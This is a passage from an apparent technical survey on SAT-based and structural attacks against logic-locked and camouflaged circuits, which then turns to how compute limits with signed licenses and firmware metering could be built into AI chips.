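*Reverse Engineering Camouflaged Sequential Circuits Without Scan Access* (El Massad, Garg and Tripunitara, 2017) illustrates the difference scan access makes with a benchmark circuit called s27. The circuit has four inputs, one output and three flip-flops, and two of its gates may each be a NAND or a NOR. With scan access, the attacker can treat it as a combinational circuit with seven inputs and four outputs, and two queries identify both gates. Without scan access, the attacker can only reset the chip, apply inputs and watch the single output. That output is 0 on the first tick whatever the two gates are, so a single input reveals nothing about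 them. But with a certain sequence of two inputs, the output after the second is 1 only if one gate is a NAND and the other a NOR, which is the correct pair.

### The attack without scan access

Their attack searches for distinguishing sequences of inputs instead of single inputs. It uses a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach and looks for one that violates a given condition. Here the condition is that two surviving candidates always produce the same output. The model checker starts with short sequences and tries longer ones only when it finds no more short ones. One way to search is to unroll the circuit by putting a copy of it into the formula for every clock tick. A sequence of ten inputs takes ten copies, while the ordinary attack needs one.

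Knowing when to stop is also harder for sequential circuits. Deciding whether the inputs tried so far are enough is a co-NP problem for combinational circuits. For sequential circuits, El Massad and colleagues show only that it is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Their program therefore starts with two tests that need less computation. It checks whether only one candidate remains, and then whether all remaining candidates compute the same outputs and next state from every state.

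They camouflaged 32 randomly chosen gates in each of 16 circuits, ten times per circuit, and recovered the full function in 135 of the 160 runs. The table gives some of the results, along with a larger circuit outside the 160 runs.

| Circuit | Gates | Flip-flops | Successes in ten runs | Longest successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s400 | 162 | 21 | 7 | 6 days |
| s1196 | 529 | 18 | 10 | 40 minutes |
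| s5378 | 2,779 | 179 | 1 | 23 minutes |
| s9234 | 5,597 | 228 | 0 | |
| b14 | 5,678 | 245 | 10 | 9.5 hours |
| s38584 | 19,253 | 1,452 | 0 (program crashed) | |

The 2015 attack, which had scan access, broke s5378, s9234 and s38584 in under 42 minutes each, even with more camouflaged gates. Losing scan access therefore made these circuits much harder to attack. But size alone doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds. Without scan access, the attack succeeded every time on b14, part of a processor, but failed in three runs on the tiny s400. El Massad and colleagues suggest that s400 is hard because it has only 3 inputs and 6 outputs for its 21 flip-flops, while b14 has 32 inputs and 54 outputs. Even the failed runs on s400 identified at least 30 of the 32 gates, which leaves at most four combinations.

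Later attacks improved on these times. *Cute-Lock* (2025) lists KC2, which reuses the solver's work from one call to the next and keeps simplifying what it has learned about the key. Another attack, RANE, treats the circuit's unknown starting state as part of the key. *Fun-SAT* (2021) replaces many solver calls with simulations that take less computation. On one family of locks for sequential circuits, 91 percent of its attempts succeeded within an hour, and it was on average 90 times faster than an earlier attack when both finished.

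### Scrambling or blocking the scan chain

Designers can try to restrict the scan chain to their own testers. One approach is to put key gates in the chain itself, so that the gates alter the bits that anyone without the key shifts in or reads out. The scan key may stay fixed or keep changing.

*ScanSAT* (2019) broke two schemes with fixed keys and one with changing keys. A scrambled scan chain is a kind of locked circuit, so an attacker can model the scrambling as extra combinational logic with extra key bits and use the SAT attack to solve for those bits too. Scrambling the chain also didn't protect an ordinary lock behind it, because the attack could recover both keys. *DynUnlock* (2020) applied similar reasoning to 128-bit scan keys that change constantly. A small circuit generates all of these keys from one fixed secret starting value, so the solver only has to find that value.

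*SeqL* (2020) offers a defense against this kind of modeling. The defense places some key gates so that they affect only the scan path, not the chip's normal operation. In the paper's test, the solver still returned a key, but a formal check showed that the key did not reproduce the original circuit.

The other approach is to block the chain. One published design stops it from shifting bits out whenever they might contain the key. Limaye, Sengupta and colleagues (2019), in *Is Robust Design-for-Security Robust Enough?*, recovered about 95 percent of this design's key bits on average, using only the chip's ordinary outputs. They also proposed a repaired design, which they report withstands all the attacks they considered.

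*Security Assessment of Dynamically Obfuscated Scan Chain Against Oracle-guided Attacks* (2021) reports that SAT attacks timed out against another changing-key scheme, which added less than 1 percent to the chip's area and power. It also argues mathematically that the difficulty of the attack grows exponentially. Time-outs are weak evidence of security because an attack that uses a better model of the same chip may succeed where the standard one fails, as happened with earlier schemes. Restricting scan access makes the attack harder, but a designer who relies on it has to get the details of the test circuitry right.

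### Formulas that stay hard

Even with an exact netlist and full scan access, the solver may not finish. Roshanisefat, Thirumala and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking the Capabilities and Limitations of SAT Solvers in Defeating Obfuscation Schemes*, ran six solvers against five early locking schemes on ordinary desktop computers. They varied the area the lock added to the circuit from 1 to 25 percent, and the running time grew exponentially with the added area. Zhong and Guin found that the number of queries grows only roughly in proportion to key length, so most of the extra time probably comes from slower individual solver calls.

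Attack time also depended on the solver. For the largest locks, the fastest solver took about a third as long as the slowest, but a different one was best for small locks. Some solvers needed far more memory than others, and the one that needs the least may be the only one that can run on very large problems. The ranking of the locks also changed with the circuit. Interfering key gates were harder to break on c2670, but a scheme designed to corrupt many outputs was harder on c3540. A lock's survival for a day is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on another circuit or against another solver.

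Certain structures are hard for all of them. *NNgSAT* (Azar, Kamali and colleagues, 2020) lists large multipliers, big trees of identical gates, routing networks and systolic arrays, which are grids of small arithmetic units that pass data to their neighbors. AI accelerators contain many multipliers, so this matters for any lock placed in their arithmetic. The difficulty depends partly on how many conditions the formula has per variable. With few, the solver finds a solution easily, and with many, it soon runs into a contradiction. For formulas with three variables in each condition, the search is longest at around four to six conditions per variable. Some locks add routing blocks to produce formulas in this range.

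Azar and colleagues trained a neural network on small problems of this kind and used its predictions to guide the solver when a call took too long. The guided attack broke 93.5 percent of the locked circuits with complex structures on which the ordinary attack had got stuck.

*Late Breaking Results* (Hu, Cherupalli and colleagues, 2024) presents a simpler method. The attacker fixes four of the circuit's inputs in each of the 16 possible ways and runs a separate SAT attack on each simplified circuit. Each attack may return a different key, which needs to be right only for inputs with those four fixed values. The attacker then adds a selector to the netlist that applies the right key for each input.

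The test circuits were locked with lookup tables (small blocks of memory that can imitate any gate) using 156 key bits. If the 16 attacks run in parallel, the slowest one determines the total time.

| Circuit | Ordinary attack | Slowest of the 16 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| c3540 | 44 hours | 9 minutes |
| c880 | 12 hours | 3 minutes |
| c6288 (multiplier) | 2.4 hours | 4 minutes |
| c2670 | 25 hours | 16 hours |
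| c5315 | 30 minutes | 94 minutes |

Dividing the problem would have been faster even on a single processor core for six of the eight circuits tested, but it was slower for c5315. The resulting netlist works only with the added selector. If the attacker loaded one of these partial keys into a locked chip that stores a single key, the chip would still give wrong outputs for some inputs.

SAT solvers keep getting better, recently with the help of AI. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) reports that language models helped optimize the solver that won the 2025 SAT Competition, the field's annual contest. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that repeatedly rewrote solvers from the 2024 competition, producing versions that outperformed the 2025 winners. These gains were measured on contest problems, so the gains on locked circuits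 may be larger or smaller. But a lock that is safe only because today's solvers are too slow may not stay safe for the life of the chip.

### From thousands of gates to billions

The largest circuit in the 2015 camouflaging experiments had about 19,000 gates. By Petrie's figures, an H100 has up to 20 billion, about a million times as many. An attack on the whole chip with 70 queries would produce a formula describing 142 copies of it, or nearly 3 trillion gates. Modern solvers handle millions of variables, so a direct attack on a complete accelerator is infeasible.

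But the flip-flops divide the chip into many combinational pieces, and Azar and colleagues point out that someone with scan access can attack each piece independently. Pieces without key bits need no attack. If a lock sits in a module of 20,000 gates, the same 70 queries produce a formula of fewer than 3 million gates.

Working on small pieces is somewhat less efficient because, as Zhong and Guin found, pieces with fewer outputs give less information per query. This loss is minor compared with the gain from making the formula smaller.

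Most of the remaining difficulty lies outside the solver, in finding the locked module among billions of unlabeled gates and extracting it without errors. Software can group gates into registers, adders and other common blocks, but Karadağ and colleagues found that no method automates the whole analysis and that working out what a design does still depends on experts. They could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 publications they surveyed, so claims about automatic analysis of large netlists deserve some caution. A designer can also make dividing the chip into modules less useful to the attacker by spreading the lock over many modules or putting it inside large multipliers. Safety therefore depends less on the chip's total gate count than on the size and structure of the largest locked piece and how hard that piece is to find.

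### A working function, not the original gates

A successful attack recovers a circuit that behaves like the original, though its individual gates may be different. For example, an AND gate followed by an inverter behaves exactly like a NAND gate, so an attacker can't tell from the inputs and outputs which of them is on the chip.

Keshavarz, Schellenberg and colleagues (2018) note in *SAT-based Reverse Engineering of Gate-Level Schematics using Fault Injection and Probing* that a circuit that is only functionally equivalent to the original may be useless for attacks that depend on signals inside the chip. Work that combines SAT solving with physical probing has tried to recover the actual gates, but only in small circuits, which had 6 and 20 gates in their study.

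An equivalent function is enough for a pirate who wants to manufacture a copy, but it may not be enough to work out what a particular physical gate does, which someone might want to know in order to alter it.

### A checklist

The SAT attack is a realistic threat to a particular circuit when all of the following hold:

- **Netlist:** the attacker has the gates and wires of the locked part, with no errors except those the key can absorb.
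- **Secret:** what is missing from the netlist is a fixed set of bits, and those bits affect outputs that the attacker can observe.
- **Oracle:** the attacker owns a working chip that contains the correct secret and answers as many queries as the attack needs, consistently enough for the solver to use.
- **Internal state:** the attacker can set and read the flip-flops around the locked part, or short sequences of ordinary inputs are enough to distinguish the keys.
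- **Solvable formula:** the locked part is small and simple enough for a solver, or the attacker can divide it into pieces that are.
- **Goal:** a working key or an equivalent circuit gives the attacker what they want.

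## Locks designed to resist the SAT attack

The tree of AND gates that made c2670 the hardest of the 2015 benchmarks became the model for a family called point-function locks. In these locks, a wrong key changes the output for only one input pattern. They force the standard SAT attack to make an enormous number of queries, but researchers have broken most of them in other ways.

### One wrong key per query

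Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues proposed one of the first locks designed to resist the SAT attack in *SARLock*. The lock compares the circuit's input with the key and flips an output bit when the two match, unless the key is the correct one. A wrong key therefore produces a wrong output for exactly one input, the one equal to the key. The table shows a two-bit version whose correct key is 10.

| Input | Key 00 | Key 01 | Key 10 | Key 11 |
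|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 01 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 10 | right | right | right | right |
| 11 | right | right | right | wrong |

Each query rules out at most one key, and the attack can't finish until it has ruled out every wrong one. With two key bits that takes three queries, and with *k* key bits it takes 2ᵏ − 1. For *k* = 64 that is about 18 billion billion queries, which would take 585 years at a billion per second. A real attack would be slower, because each query also requires a solver call.

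*Mitigating SAT Attack on Logic Locking* (Xie and Srivastava, 2016) introduced Anti-SAT, which uses two blocks of logic that take the same *n* input bits. Each block first XORs those bits with its own *n*-bit half of the key. The first block then outputs 1 for only one pattern of the resulting bits, and the second outputs 0 for only that same pattern. An AND gate combines the two outputs, and the circuit gives a wrong output whenever the gate outputs 1. If the two halves of the key are equal, the blocks' outputs always differ, so the gate always outputs 0. If the halves differ, the gate outputs 1 for a single input pattern.

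Zhou and Zhang (2021), in *Generalized SAT-Attack-Resistant Logic Locking*, count 256 keys for *n* = 4, of which 16 are correct. Each input rules out a separate group of 15 wrong keys, so the attacker has to try all 16 inputs to rule out all 240. In general, the attack needs 2ⁿ queries for a key of 2*n* bits, so Anti-SAT needs a 128-bit key to resist the attack for the same 585 years.

This count assumes that the attacker treats every key bit as unknown. Zhong and Guin explain why the SAT attack can still break Anti-SAT, and a related scheme called CAS-Lock, if the attacker fixes some key bits first. If the attacker sets the first half of an Anti-SAT key to any value, the key is correct only if the second half has the same value. Every other value of the second half produces an error on the one pattern for which the first block outputs 1, so a single query with that pattern rules them all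 out. This requires the attacker to know the locking scheme and recognize which key bits feed which block.

### Query count against corruption

A wrong key in a 64-bit SARLock causes an error on only one of 2^64 input patterns, which makes the SAT attack slow but also means that a dishonest foundry hardly needs an attack. The foundry could load a random key into its surplus chips, and a chip that processed a billion random patterns per second would make a mistake about once in 585 years.

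A short calculation shows that this is a general problem. Let *ε* be the smallest share of inputs on which any wrong key fails. A random query rules out each wrong key with a probability of at least *ε*, so after *q* random queries the expected number of wrong keys left is at most

2ᵏ(1 − *ε*)^*q*.

This drops below one once *q* exceeds about 0.69*k*/*ε*. If every wrong 64-bit key fails on at least 1 percent of inputs, about 4,400 random queries are enough. A lock can therefore require a very large number of queries only if some of its wrong keys give correct outputs on almost all inputs. *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* (Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, 2021) reports a proof that a trade-off of this kind applies to every logic locking technique.

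Zhou and Zhang dispute an earlier, stronger claim that raising corruption always reduces the number of queries. They generalize Anti-SAT so that an input can rule out many wrong keys, including keys that other inputs also rule out, but for each input they keep one wrong key that fails only on that input. The attack still needs 2ⁿ queries, although most wrong keys now fail much more often.

Their construction is compatible with the calculation above, because *ε* depends on the least corrupting key and the construction raises the corruption of the others. It gives less protection than the average corruption implies, because an attacker can eliminate the badly failing keys with a modest number of random queries and keep one that fails on a single input.

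### Stripped functionality

The locks described so far add logic but leave the original circuit intact. Stripped-functionality locking changes the circuit itself so that it gives wrong outputs on certain protected input patterns. The designer then adds a restore unit, which corrects those outputs if it holds the right key.

*Functional Analysis Attacks on Logic Locking* (Sirone and Subramanyan, 2018) illustrates the simplest version, TTLock, with a four-input circuit that outputs 1 when *d* is 1 or when at least two of *a*, *b* and *c* are 1. The designer protects the pattern *abcd* = 1001, for which the stripped circuit outputs 0 instead of 1. The restore unit flips the output whenever the input equals the key, so the key 1001 repairs the circuit. Under the wrong key 0110, the restore unit leaves the error at 1001 and adds another by flipping the correct output for 0110.

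In TTLock, every wrong key fails on the protected pattern, so an attacker who happens to query that pattern eliminates all of them at once. SARLock has no such query. But the chance of hitting the pattern within *q* queries is only *q*/2ᵏ, so the attack on TTLock still takes centuries when *k* is 64.

The broader family, SFLL, protects more than one pattern to increase corruption. In the SFLL-flex variant, the designer chooses *c* patterns of *k* bits each. According to Liu and colleagues, a wrong key fails on a fraction *c*·2⁻ᵏ of inputs. When *c* is a power of two, the SAT attack succeeds within *q* queries with probability *qc*·2⁻ᵏ. If a wrong key fails on one input in *N*, the attack therefore needs at most about *N* queries, as the table shows.

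| Protected patterns | Bits per pattern | A wrong key fails on | Time for that many queries at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 input in 18 billion billion | 585 years |
| 16 | 64 | 1 in 1.2 billion billion | 37 years |
| 16 | 48 | 1 in 18 trillion | 5 hours |
| 16 | 32 | 1 in 270 million | 0.3 seconds |

Liu and colleagues looked for a setting that would both resist the SAT attack and seriously disrupt programs, but found none. They simulated a 32-bit 80386 processor with a locked multiplier whose output was random whenever its inputs matched a corrupted pattern, and ran nine general programs and five image-recognition tasks on it. Neural networks are especially hard to protect in this way because they tolerate many small errors, which matters for locks on AI accelerators.

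Their alternative, Strong Anti-SAT, concentrates the errors on the patterns that matter most to the programs. The calculation with *ε* still applies, because the attacker can draw queries from a real workload instead of choosing them at random. But a processor performs so many operations that even rare errors can be disruptive. If every wrong key made the multiplier fail once in a billion operations, many programs would soon crash, and ruling out every wrong 64-bit key could take about 44 billion workload queries. A lock may therefore be able to disrupt these programs and still require many queries to attack, but this is much harder to achieve for programs that can tolerate an occasional wrong product.

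### Accepting a nearly correct key

Two attacks from 2017, AppSAT and Double DIP, exploit low corruption. AppSAT mixes random queries into the SAT attack and stops when its current key has failed on very few of them for several rounds. Double DIP looks for queries that each rule out at least two wrong keys.

Designers responded by combining a point-function lock with conventional key gates, so that a random key would often produce wrong outputs. Zhou and Zhang report that AppSAT finds the key bits for the conventional gates, leaving only the point-function lock, whose key bits barely affect the outputs.

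*Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) describes a public competition whose results fit this account. The circuits combined conventional, randomly placed key gates with a stripped-functionality lock called SFLL-rem. One team set the SFLL-rem bits at random, ran the SAT attack on the others and recovered every conventional key bit. Other teams recovered fewer than half of the conventional bits. None of these teams recovered any SFLL-rem bits, but keeping those bits secret may not be worth much, because they affect the output on very few inputs.

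Someone who needs a perfect copy may be able to repair the remaining errors. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (Tambe, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) describes "bypass" attacks, which add a small circuit that recognizes the few failing patterns and corrects the output. This works for someone manufacturing a new chip, but a foundry can't add gates to finished locked chips.

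### Finding the added logic

Logic that reacts to one pattern in 2⁶⁴ looks unusual in a netlist. In Anti-SAT, one input of the final AND gate is almost always 0 and the other almost always 1, and gates with such lopsided inputs are rare in ordinary circuits. An attacker who identifies this gate can restore the original circuit by replacing the gate's output with a constant 0, without needing the key or a working chip. Lengthening the key makes the gate easier to spot.

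Stripped functionality was partly a response to such removal attacks, since cutting out the restore unit leaves a circuit that is wrong on the protected patterns. According to *Threats on Logic Locking* (2019), SFLL resisted every attack known when it appeared. But the wiring that creates the errors has to contain the protected pattern. In the four-input example, the gate that detects 1001 has inverters on *b* and *c*, whereas it would have none if the key were 1111.

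Sirone and Subramanyan developed an analysis that looks for this wiring in TTLock and in SFLL-HD, a variant that protects every pattern that differs from a secret pattern in a fixed number of bits. They defeated 65 of 80 locked circuits. For 58 of those 65, analyzing the netlist left exactly one candidate key, so they didn't need a working chip. When several candidates remain, a modified SAT attack can use a working chip to find which one, if any, is correct. This also works on locks that resist the standard SAT attack, because it considers only the remaining candidates.

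The analysis doesn't cover SFLL-flex or the variants that strip functionality in other ways. Liu and colleagues describe a later method that found the protected patterns of SFLL-flex in many benchmarks. It searches for inputs where flipping a single bit is unusually likely to change the output. Designers can counter it by choosing patterns that stand out less.

*Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (April 2026) compares locks on four larger circuits with 128 key bits each. The table shows the time in seconds to break each lock, using the SAT attack for the two conventional locks and a structural attack called KRATT for the others.

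| Circuit | XOR/XNOR key gates | Lookup tables | Anti-SAT | TTLock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b17_C | 63 | 40 | 59 | 398 |
| b19_C | 3,270 | 5,034 | 414 | 21,845 |
| b20_C | 19 | 23 | 23 | 147 |
| b22_C | 47 | 48 | 39 | 219 |

These Anti-SAT locks should have lasted 585 years based on the query count, but they lasted only 23 seconds to 7 minutes, no better than the conventional locks. Breaking TTLock took longer, about six hours on the largest circuit, but that is still practical.

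### Hard formulas and ciphers

Point-function locks increase the number of queries the attack needs. Other designs make each solver call harder, without limiting how often a wrong key corrupts the output. Full-Lock, for example, routes wires through a network of switches. The key sets the order in which the wires come out and which ones the network inverts. With 64 wires, there are about 10⁸⁹ possible orders.

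McDaniel, Zuzak and Srivastava (2024), in *Removal of SAT-Hard Instances in Logic Obfuscation Through Inference of Functionality*, show that an attacker can trace the network's wires one at a time instead of testing whole orders. Changing one input wire changes one output wire, so 65 observations of the network reveal where all 64 wires go. The attacker can't observe the network directly, but can often infer its behavior from the chip's ordinary outputs. They broke Full-Lock on benchmark circuits this way and proved that attacking InterLock, a successor with extra logic inside the switches, takes only a polynomial number of queries. As a defense, they propose computing functions of several hidden signals inside the network, so that one input no longer maps to one output.

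A cipher is a better-tested source of hard formulas. One lock from 2016 feeds the locking key and a fixed message into AES, the standard encryption algorithm, and uses the 128 output bits to control ordinary key gates. A solver can't work backward through AES to the key. But the April 2026 study showed that an attacker can separate the cipher from the rest of the netlist and treat its 128 outputs as the unknown key. The SAT attack then took 3.4 to 11.4 hours to recover the original design of each of the four circuits.

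The locking key stayed secret, but someone copying the design doesn't need it because they can leave out the cipher. A foundry with surplus locked chips still needs the key, since those chips contain the cipher and accept only its key. According to the study, this lock can prevent overproduction but not piracy.

The study proposes a replacement in which a compact cipher produces the key for a TTLock, and small lookup tables with their own key bits hide the connection between the two. The original SAT attack, AppSAT, Double DIP and several structural attacks failed to break it within three days. With the smallest cipher, the lock added 1.6 percent to the area of the largest circuit and 106 percent to that of the smallest, so it suits large designs better.

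It is encouraging that the lock went unbroken for three days, but according to the study, a structural attack might separate the stripped circuit from the restore unit. With the smallest cipher, TTLock compares 32 input bits, so the stripped circuit would be wrong for only one of about 4 billion combinations of those bits, which could be close enough for someone copying the design. The cipher mainly protects the key, and an attacker may have other ways to recover it. The study cites an earlier lock that hid logic inside the rounds of a cipher and was broken by measuring the chip's power consumption.

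### Encoded inputs and changing keys

SCONE, a stripped-functionality lock published in 2025, adds extra inputs to the locked circuit, each the XOR of some of the original inputs. Its designers reasoned that adding *m* inputs to the original *n* would increase an attacker's search from 2ⁿ patterns to 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ. *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking* (Saha, Nabeel et al., July 2026) showed that this is wrong. In a circuit with three original inputs and two extra ones, only eight of the 32 five-bit patterns can occur, because the original inputs determine the extra ones.

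SCONE's encoder can be on the chip or outside it. When it is on the chip, Saha and colleagues can work out the hidden encoding from the netlist with ordinary linear algebra. They recovered it exactly in every test on ten benchmark circuits and on an ARM Cortex-M0, a small commercial processor. Recovery on the processor took 110 seconds with 200 extra inputs and 226 seconds with 400. They don't claim to recover the encoding when it happens outside the chip, but they do claim to show that the extra inputs don't enlarge the search.

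Neither result reveals the locking key, but they remove the main reason SCONE is harder to break than older stripped-functionality locks. Saha and colleagues suggest adding AND operations to the encoding so that it is no longer linear. None of the attacks they tried on 14 circuits broke this version, though they say that non-linearity alone does not prove the lock is secure.

Dynamic locks keep changing the bits that control the key gates. STREAMLOCK, introduced in 2026, uses a 128-bit key to start a stream cipher, which generates new masking bits on every clock cycle. The standard SAT attack assumes that the same input always gives the same output under a given key, so it doesn't apply directly.

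In October 2026 Tambe and colleagues tested the original version, which masks only the circuit's final outputs. The masked outputs were wrong for 27 of 32 test inputs on a tiny circuit and for at least 199 of 200 on two larger ones. But the correct values were still in the netlist just before the mask, and reading them there gave no errors on any of the three circuits, so the strength of the cipher made no difference.

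They then moved the masks to wires inside the circuit. On the largest benchmark, an attacker who didn't know which 22 wires had masks would have about 10⁴⁵ combinations to consider. But as they acknowledge, an attacker who knows the selection method could rerun it to find the wires, and then reconstruct the original function without error. Given the true values on the masked wires over eight clock ticks, a solver also recovered the 128-bit key in 1.3 seconds. This is plausible because eight ticks with 22 masks each expose 176 bits of the cipher's output, more than the key's 128.

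The final version uses at most seven different masking bits per tick. With up to ten ticks of data, the solver quickly found keys that fit the data but were wrong. With twelve, it reached its time limit of only 60 seconds. Twelve ticks expose at most 84 bits, too few to determine a 128-bit key, which would take at least 19 ticks. The experiment shows that the cap slows this solver down, but not how long the key would withstand a serious attack.

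### Gates that ignore their inputs

Camouflaging has also advanced beyond gates with three possible types. A covert gate contains transistors that are always on or always off but look normal under an electron microscope. A gate that looks like a NAND gate may ignore one of its inputs or output a constant. The attacker has to treat every gate that looks like a NAND gate as possibly covert, including the ordinary ones, which increases the number of unknown bits.

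*Designing with Deception* (Fan, Koblah and Forte, 2025) uses covert gates to make one circuit look like another, such as disguising a security block as a memory controller. Attacks on the camouflaged circuits often timed out or used up 100 gigabytes of memory, while the solver typically took milliseconds on locked versions with the same added area. Fan, Koblah and Forte know of no published break of a covert-gate circuit.

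The tests covered only four pairs of circuits with 53 to 166 nodes each. The solver's failure on such small circuits is impressive, but the result depends on the attacker having no other way to distinguish the altered transistors. Fan and colleagues assume that sensors on the chip counter optical probing, and they leave fault injection and non-invasive side-channel measurements for later work. Covert gates, like other camouflaging, can't hide the design from the foundry.

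### What should count as secure

Many papers in this field call a lock "provably secure" when they have proved that the SAT attack needs exponentially many queries. Such a proof covers only attackers who learn about the key by querying the chip and ignore the structure of the netlist, so a lock can be worthless even when its proof is correct, as the Anti-SAT results show. Saha and colleagues consider it a central lesson of the literature that resisting the SAT attack does not imply resisting structural analysis. Karimian (2026), in *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust*, adds that key size alone guarantees little, and wants evaluations to include corruption, approximate recovery, leaks through the circuit's structure and physical exposure of the key.

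A broader kind of proof is possible under the standard in *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (El Massad, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which requires that the locked netlist reveal nothing about the key or the intended function, even to someone who knows the locking method and the design software. Conventional locks fail this standard because design software simplifies the circuit before the lock is added. In the paper's example, a small circuit with a two-bit key would compute just *A* AND *B* if the key were 00. The software would have built that function from two gates, but the locked netlist contains gates that the function wouldn't have needed, so 00 can't be the key. On larger benchmarks, a practical attack based on this reasoning recovered a significant fraction of the key bits without a working chip.

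Their own lock, Meerkat, hides the function before the software turns it into gates, and they prove that it meets the definition. The guarantee is limited because it assumes that the attacker has no working chip and initially thinks every function the netlist could compute is equally likely. A foundry that knows it is building a multiplier can rule out most of those functions.

Researchers also disagree about which attacker to test against first. The usual view is that an attacker with a working chip is stronger, so a good lock should resist that attacker. In December 2025, Karn, Mankali and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Logic Encryption* that designers should start with attackers who have only the netlist, because these attackers need fewer resources and nearly anyone could break a lock that they can break. A practical reason for this order is that, as El Massad and colleagues point out,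 nobody can buy a working chip during a product's first production run, or at any time if the chip is made only for a government.

This makes sense as a first test, but Karn and colleagues also call resistance to attackers with a working chip the weaker form of defense. That can't be right in general, because those attackers also have the netlist, so a lock that resisted all of them would also resist attackers who have only the netlist. The argument is persuasive only because "resists the SAT attack" has usually meant resistance to a single method.

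Their own design shows what a test can miss when the attacker has no working chip. They write the circuit's gates as a string of bits, encrypt the string with AES and build a new circuit from the result. A second circuit corrects the first one's outputs. In their tests, machine-learning attacks on the key gates mostly did little better than guessing. They left attacks that use a working chip to future work. But the finished design has only two key bits for each output, and according to the equations in the paper, these bits determine only whether the output is correct or inverted. An attacker could therefore find a working key from a working chip's outputs for a single input.

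## How a compute limit is built into an AI chip

A designer loads the key into a locked circuit once, and the chip then works permanently. A compute limit must be able to run out, so the chip must count the work it does and check each new authorization.

### Meters, licenses and throttles

O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on work by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, divide a compute-limiting mechanism into a meter, a license and a throttle. The meter counts the chip's work, the license is a digital message that grants an allowance, and the throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. Prepaid electricity works similarly. The customer enters a code, the meter counts down, and a switch cuts the power at zero.

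A meter could count various things, and each reflects a different kind of work.

| What the meter counts | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|
| Uses of the floating-point arithmetic units | High-accuracy matrix multiplication |
| Uses of the integer arithmetic units | High-speed matrix multiplication |
| Data moved to and from memory | Model weights and batches of training data |
| Data moved between chips | Training or running one model on many chips |
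| Energy or clock cycles | How heavily the chip is in use overall |

Modern GPUs (graphics processors, the most common AI accelerators) already track many of these quantities. A count of arithmetic operations comes closest to measuring how much training a chip has done, but it requires adding up the activity of many separate units. Counting clock cycles requires only one counter, but it measures time more than work, so an idle chip may use up its allowance as fast as a busy one.

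The throttle can stop or slow a single function, such as memory transfers, or the whole chip. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which a GPU drops to 1 percent of its normal performance when its license expires. An owner would then need 100 unlicensed chips to do the work of one licensed chip, if the work divides neatly among them.

Chip makers have some experience selling functions this way. Under Intel On Demand, customers bought licenses to unlock features that were present in their processors but switched off. The program is a precedent for issuing licenses that chips act on, but it is weaker evidence about security, because a customer who cheated Intel would have saved the price of a feature, while the owner of a large AI cluster might gain far more by removing a limit.

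### How a chip recognizes a genuine license

A license is a small file that anybody could write, so the chip needs a way to detect forgeries. The proposed designs use public-key signatures. The authorizer signs the license with its private key, and the chip checks the signature with the public key, which cannot be used to produce one.

RSA, an older signature method than the one in Petrie's embedded design, can be shown with small numbers. In this example, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message 4, the authorizer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The chip checks it by raising 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message, so the signature is valid. If a forger changes the message to 5 but keeps the signature 16, the check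 fails because the remainder is still 4.

A key this small is insecure because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and use the factors to calculate the private key. Real RSA keys contain numbers of 600 digits or more, and their security depends on how hard such numbers are to factor. The authorizer also signs a short fingerprint of the license instead of the full text, so the signature is the same length for every license.

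A signature shows who issued a license, but the signature is equally valid on a copy. Without further precautions, an owner could buy one license and load it onto a thousand chips, or reload it onto the same chip every week. To prevent its use on multiple chips, the license can include the identity number of a single chip, which the owner must not be able to change.

Each license must include something that changes, so that the owner can't reuse it on the same chip. One option is a counter. The authorizer numbers each chip's licenses, and the chip stores the highest number it has accepted. O'Gara and colleagues write that the chip should reject any number lower than the last one. It also has to reject the last number, or the owner could load the newest license repeatedly.

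The other option is a nonce, a number used only once. The chip generates a nonce and sends it out, the authorizer signs a license containing it, and the chip accepts only a license that matches. A counter lets the authorizer issue licenses in advance, but the chip needs memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner can't restore to an earlier state. With a random nonce, the chip doesn't have to remember old licenses, but it needs a good source of randomness and must exchange messages with the authorizer for every license.

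### The firmware design

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes putting the limit into firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip, so that the manufacturer could add it to existing chips through an update. The design's usage meter counts clock cycles, partly because every AI chip can count them and partly because the aim was only to turn chips on or off. Each license contains a chip's identity number, a license number, an allowance and the regulator's signature.

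The mechanism works as follows:

1. When the chip starts up or an allowance runs out, the firmware looks in memory for an unused license.
2. It checks that the license is for this chip, that the license number is higher than any used before, that the allowance makes sense (a negative one would not) and that the signature is valid.
3. If no license passes, the chip sends an error message and does no computing until the owner supplies a valid one.
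4. If a license passes, the firmware records its number as used and adds the allowance to the meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts, and the firmware returns to step 1.

The limit is only as strong as the security features already on the chip. The chip must verify the manufacturer's signature on its firmware before starting, or the owner could install firmware without the limit. It also needs rollback protection, which blocks older versions that the manufacturer signed before the limit existed. Finally, it must store its identity and the numbers of used licenses in memory that survives a loss of power and that the owner can't easily alter.

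Nvidia's product documentation for the H100 lists firmware verification and rollback protection. Rollback protection has to store the lowest permitted firmware version, so Petrie infers that the H100 has suitable memory. It is unclear how much of that memory is free. Petrie suggests using spare bits in the chip's electronic fuses, which the chip can set but never reset, and guesses that there may be tens or hundreds of spare bits.

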